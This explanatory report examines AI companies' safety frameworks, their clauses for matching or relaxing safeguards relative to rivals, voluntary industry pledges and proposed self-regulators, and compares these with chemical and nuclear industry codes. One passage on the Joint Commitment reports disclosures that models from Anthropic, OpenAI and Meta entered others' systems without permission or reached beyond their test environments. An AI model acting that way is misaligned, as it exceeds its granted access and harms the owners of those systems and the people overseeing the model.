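The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In that case, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as long as necessary to get one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

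The clause "Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a closer race. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. If three rivals had excellent safeguards and a fourth published nothing, Anthropic would not have to delay under this clause, even if its own safeguards were worse than those of the first three.

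Under "general upleveling," Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a safeguard if even one competitor has a significantly better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It does not necessarily promise a delay.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is when free-riding does the most damage. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances its promise doesn't cover, but rivals and regulators can't count on that.

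Anthropic judges for itself whether a scenario applies, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the company also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors. Anthropic must then publish an analysis comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

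### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

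On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

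METR, which had already looked at Anthropic's private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

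METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't settle the question. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but it means that competition limits both how far the promise goes and how far outsiders can check it. If a model crosses the threshold, any heavily redacted risk report that covers it must undergo outside review, and the two delay clauses may apply. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

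### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

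In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because it says they do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar safeguards, but it doesn't set out a procedure for deciding.

OpenAI sets itself a requirement and describes how it may loosen it, while Anthropic is free to proceed by default and describes when it will hold back. OpenAI's commitment is somewhat firmer on paper, because a rival's carelessness doesn't release OpenAI from it unless OpenAI also takes several further steps. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals' conduct meets the condition.

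The clauses could also trigger one another. If a fourth developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, Google DeepMind may decide that too few others are taking part, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors no longer applies. All three could end up with weaker safeguards without violating their own frameworks.

### How graders rate the frameworks

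Independent graders have given the frameworks low marks. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company put a number on the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would stop development.

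These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, also covers what companies do. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five were in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Both assessments were made before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so neither shows whether replacing the pause with public goals and risk reports made the policy better or worse.

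### Six weeks alone

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, without waiting for its rivals to slow down. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities.

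Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, which also means the delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks.

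The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI increasingly automates AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

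All these estimates are very uncertain, and they measure when dangerous AI arrives, not how safe it is on arrival. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worth far more than a delay of two or three days. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it did. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause.

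Some critics consider the whole approach too timid. The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the new measures to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

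The delay shows that a developer can accept some disadvantage alone, even after saying that it can't commit to the industry-wide standard alone. But Anthropic chose the delay's timing, length and purpose. Appendix A doesn't seem to have required the delay, and Anthropic could end the next one after a week without breaking a promise.

### Did other developers copy Anthropic?

Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would set off a "race to the top", with rivals adopting similar safeguards. It says this partly happened, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and days before the Seoul commitments to publish such policies.

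Developers also had other reasons to adopt such policies. The British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, was recommending such policies to the whole industry. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for other companies to agree, since it showed that a commercial developer could operate under such a policy. But similar texts alone don't show who influenced whom, and once California and the EU began to require safety frameworks, companies had a legal reason to write them.

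In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a more direct way for practices to spread. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because AI developers compete fiercely for researchers, but the evidence is his own recollection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

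Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages its rivals to race on capabilities as well as on safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Whether the example justifies speeding up the field depends on how much rivals copy. The gradings suggest that they could copy much more, since the highest-scoring framework got 35%, while a company could have reached 52% by borrowing the best of what others had already written.

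Developers may copy each other's escape clauses as readily as they copy safeguards. By May 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had clauses in their safety commitments that let them do less if their rivals did less.

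## What have AI companies adopted together, and how binding is it?

AI companies have accepted four joint pledges since 2023 and set up an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. None of these arrangements is legally binding. None gives an outside body the power to inspect a company, and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking one. They differ more in how precise they are, which affects whether an outsider could tell that a company had broken a commitment.

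| Arrangement | Companies | What they promised | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 6 by the end of 2024 | To work together on safety research and share information | Nobody | No known penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | To publish a safety framework and keep to it | Each company | Bad publicity |
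| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Unclear | Ten broad principles | Nobody | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have employees and outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't safely do. The remaining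 two promises were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The September text would therefore cover a small developer's new model that improved on its previous best but fell short of GPT-4, while the July text would not.

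The White House created no way to monitor the promises or tell the public about progress. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to fill that gap by scoring all sixteen companies. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

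Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vaguely worded promises.

| Company | Score | Signed | In the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
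| OpenAI | 83.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | 36.7% (probably a misprint for 50.0%) | September 2023 | No |
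| Inflection | 36.7% | July 2023 | No |
| Palantir | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13.3% | July 2024 | No |

The average was 53.3%, which matches the individual scores only if Adobe's is 50%. Even OpenAI met only 25 of the 30 indicators. For example, it had not shown that it had an insider-threat programme or reported its models' limitations.

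### Where companies did well and badly

Companies scored highest on helping people recognise AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the sixteen companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Many of them follow an existing industry standard, C2PA, for attaching a record of a file's origin. A promise may be easier to keep when a detailed standard already exists. But six of the eight companies sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard, so they might have followed it even without their promise to the White House.

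Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, because the five companies that scored above zero got at most two points each, which makes the highest possible total 10 out of 48, or about 21%.

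Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, with eight at zero. This is harder to excuse than silence about how they protect model weights, because a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret, whereas a reward attracts more reports if people know about it.

All sixteen companies belonged to a government-run AI safety consortium, so each got a point for joining a forum for sharing information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose published red-teaming covered every danger the White House had listed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

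### What the scores leave open

The scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight promises was to publish information, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and still scored badly. Some of the companies that got no points for protecting weights hardly develop models.

Wang and colleagues also scored generously by giving credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

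The study also has no baseline for what the companies were doing before July 2023 or would have done without the pledge. A score of 80% could mean that the pledge changed a company's behaviour or that the company had promised what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the July 2023 signatories, who averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the two-month head start probably explains little of the difference.

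Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that each promise be tailored to companies that can act on it. They also want companies to publish what they did, for instance in a report six months after signing. Outsiders could then check whether a company had kept its promise without searching hundreds of documents.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

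Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House promises. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum is a non-profit association that publishes technical reports on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds. It wrote some of these reports partly to help companies carry out their voluntary commitments.

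The Forum also gives its members a private channel for warnings. In March 2025, it announced that all of them had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. For example, a developer that discovers a new way to get around a model's safeguards can warn the others before attackers use it against them. This cooperation needs little enforcement and is much easier to sustain than an agreement to buy expensive safeguards, because a company that shares a warning gives up little and can expect useful warnings in return.

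The Forum has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, so a member that ignored its technical reports would face no formal consequence. A company expelled from the Forum could continue to train and sell models as before.

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, and it directly earned some companies a point for sharing information about risks. But the members are also large developers with safety teams and a lot to publish, and all six were among the first to sign. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

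### Seoul and the deadline that companies could meet on paper

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific about what each company had to produce. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, how the company would keep its models below them, and what it would do if it couldn't. Companies could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

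Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more, including Nvidia, joined later. The group was more international than the signatories of either White House pledge. It included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

At least twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave twelve frameworks low marks. Some were late. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, and took about six months to finish the final version it had promised within three. More seriously, almost none of the frameworks had a clear stopping point, which was central to the Seoul promise. A company could therefore meet the deadline while leaving out the hardest part of what it had promised.

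When Google was accused of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent, no official or tribunal had the job of deciding whether it had. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians made the accusation in an open letter reported by *Time*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

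### Four layers of control, and a date for hiring auditors

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the deal at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

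The text is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Its four layers are internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. The committee receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

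Most of this is general, but one clause is fairly concrete. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the clause, which requires companies to stop their models from hacking or from accessing technical systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this clause to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. An outsider could tell if a company broke this promise, at least when the owner of the hacked system noticed.

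The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies settled some with the government's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
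| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls and try to convene the independent board committee |

These dates improve on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will hire them a month before the standards for the audits are due. Each company sets its own internal standards, so six companies could pass quite different audits.

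The parties had also not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage. As the press described them, none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. If the reports go only to the board, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not whether the company passed.

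LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which is more accurate. Missing a deadline would embarrass a company in front of a president who had put his name to the agreement, and that could hurt a firm that wants government contracts or favourable policy. That pressure depends on how much the administration cares, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

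The agreement probably requires more change from some signatories than others. Anthropic already had a safety framework, outside evaluators and a procedure for involving its board. Nvidia, which could show that it had met only half of the indicators drawn from the 2023 commitments, may have more work to do. A joint pledge can therefore be useful even if it requires nothing new of the most careful company. The signatories could still add the missing detail at their regular meetings.

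### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are the least demanding of the four pledges. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation published the result on 4 December after further confidential talks. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". The first is so general that it is hard to see how a company could break it.

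The practical notes under each heading are somewhat more specific. One would let people appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. Campaigners could hold a company to that by showing that it had built a product with no such appeal.

It is unclear which companies have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists only companies whose staff contributed to the text, and has no list of signatories. It quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying that the company welcomes the principles, but contributing to them or welcoming them is weaker than promising to follow them.

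The foundation adds that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 confirms that no body checks compliance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that, after recent cyberattacks, companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens.

### How FINRA disciplines brokers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modelled it on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, which is a private non-profit but gets most of its power from federal law.

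Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for its members on matters such as how to treat customers and supervise staff. It files each proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it, invites comments and generally has to approve it before it takes effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

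FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand records and testimony. If its enforcement staff accuse a firm of breaking a rule, a hearing panel decides the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine ever, and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million.

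Members pay such fines rather than resign because a firm outside FINRA generally can't do business with the public. Expulsion therefore usually closes a firm down, and courts have wanted a public authority to supervise so great a power. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

### How much of FINRA the AI plan copies

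In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted the industry to mostly fund it, so that it could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power for large tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

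The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to proceed without federal oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

| Feature | FINRA | The planned AI authority, as of late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
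| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that serve the public | No law requires it |
| Rules | The SEC generally approves them after public comment | The authority would set standards without government oversight |
| Inspection | Examiners can demand records and testimony | It would certify outside auditors, but their powers are unknown |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
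| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |
| Money | Mostly fees from members | Mostly from industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

The plan therefore resembles FINRA in its tasks and funding but lacks the legal obligation that makes FINRA's penalties work. A developer could agree by contract to pay fines, but it could also leave, and would have reason to whenever a fine exceeded what it expected to gain from staying. The authority could still have some power over its members if customers or governments required its certificate, but it would first have to persuade them to do so.

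Even a voluntary authority could improve on the existing pledges. The Joint Commitment lets six companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and the authority could replace these with one test and one list of qualified auditors. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI were not among the three companies planning it. The six companies also have to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, quite possibly before the authority exists to certify any.

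## Have industry codes made their members safer?

Chemical companies and nuclear utilities adopted industry codes decades before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to check whether the codes worked. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme probably did not reduce its members' pollution, but it may have prevented some accidents. American nuclear plants became much safer after the industry began inspecting itself, though nobody has managed to measure how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

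### Responsible Care and pollution

By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. Responsible Care, launched in 1989, was the industry's attempt to repair its reputation. Its codes contain more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning, process safety and pollution. They specify the procedures a company should have, but not the results it should achieve. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The trade association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", expelled nobody for falling behind.

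King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

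Firms that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable firms, and King and Lenox found no sign that they improved faster afterwards. In the simpler analyses, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that joining did harm is therefore weak.

Industry-wide emissions fell by almost half over the same period. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at about their old pace. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the code. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

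### Correcting for which firms join

Comparing members with non-members can be misleading because firms choose whether to join. A code will look less effective than it is if the firms that find pollution hardest to cut join to get help, and more effective than it is if firms join because they were about to clean up anyway. This selection bias can affect any study of a voluntary programme.

A common remedy is to use an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects the outcome in no other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used the characteristics of a firm's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it already has to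 do some of the work. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to belong to the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect the Louisiana plant's emissions.

With this correction, members' plants appeared to emit 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions in the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions. One possible reason is that the label protected members from criticism and so weakened their incentive to clean up.

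The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey in Louisiana. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found no average difference on most measures and an increase of 7–9% on a few. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution, nor did King and Lenox, whose method had different weaknesses. Their stricter analysis depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period, and on unreliable output data, in which a plant whose production fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

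### Fewer accidents, perhaps

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. They studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimate that membership reduced them by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

The raw figures suggest that members were less safe. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same research, reports 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. The estimated benefit therefore comes entirely from correcting for selection. Their instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required firms to cut these, so a firm with a large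 share gave up little by promising to pollute less. Equipment that cleans chimney emissions should not affect whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

If the 69% is right, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. Members probably had more dangerous plants, but a difference that large is hard to believe. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched each member plant with similar plants outside the programme, they got a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or a little under 30%. That seems more plausible, although matching can only allow for differences that appear in the data. The main estimate is also statistically weak, since chance alone would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

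If the programme did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, costs may explain the difference. An accident is expensive for the firm that has it, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign an annual report, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading firms pressed those who were behind. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, and the firm may get little in return if the pollutant is unregulated.

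The effect may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the early members gained most, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What outside audits changed

For most of the programme's first decade, outsiders had little way of checking what members did. In 1998, a campaign group rang member plants to ask for information that the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were able and willing to provide it. The association had introduced reviews by teams led by managers from other chemical firms, but these were optional and checked only whether a company had a plan, not whether the plan worked.

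In 2002, the association decided to require its members to be certified by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to have a certificate by the end of 2007. Certificates must be renewed every three years. The change allows a better test than most because the rule applied to all existing members at once instead of only to those that wanted an audit.

Two studies found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at member plants and other plants before and after 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made the same comparison for accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

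| Study | Plants | Years | Finding about members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Pollution fell no faster than at other firms |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | 69% fewer accidents, or a little under 30% with matching |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Certification had no clear effect on pollution |
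| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Certification had no clear effect on accidents |

The accident result is the weaker of the last two because serious accidents are rare. In the 2014 version of the study, Li and colleagues had only 150 accidents over sixteen years, about 55 of them at member plants. Certification could have prevented several accidents without the statistics showing it. The association also refused to give them its membership records, so they had to assume that firms that belonged in both 2001 and 2005 had remained members in between.

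The association now reports that outside auditors visit nearly 1,200 of its members' sites. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, as 14% more sites reported them. Without figures for non-members, neither number shows what the code achieved.

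### Codes that expel members

The threat of expulsion may change which firms join. In a 2003 article, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the codes of American chemical makers, chemical distributors, forestry companies and textile makers. They found that more polluting firms tended to join codes that had no explicit threat of expulsion, and that such a threat helped prevent this adverse selection. Four codes are too few to settle the matter, because the industries differ in many other ways.

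The chemical distributors had the toughest of the four codes. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. It later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site audit, but did not publish the companies' names.

Distributors accepted this because of their suppliers. Responsible Care requires chemical makers to check how distributors handle their products, so a distributor might face a different audit from each supplier. A single audit that every supplier accepted avoided this duplication, and losing it could mean losing suppliers. Nash also describes interviews at sixteen medium-sized members of Responsible Care, all of which had started auditing the carriers that transported their chemicals. Some of them said the programme had changed little inside their own plants.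 Chemical makers were apparently readier to impose the code on their business partners than on themselves, perhaps because a customer can take its business elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the distributors' stricter code reduced spills or injuries.

### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Joseph Rees recounts its first years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and considers the institute a great success.

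About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for around two weeks. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other utilities, so they know the work and take home what they learn. The team watches operators and maintenance crews, questions managers and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public so that staff will speak frankly, but it reads them out at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive with a badly graded plant has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could shut down their own reactors.

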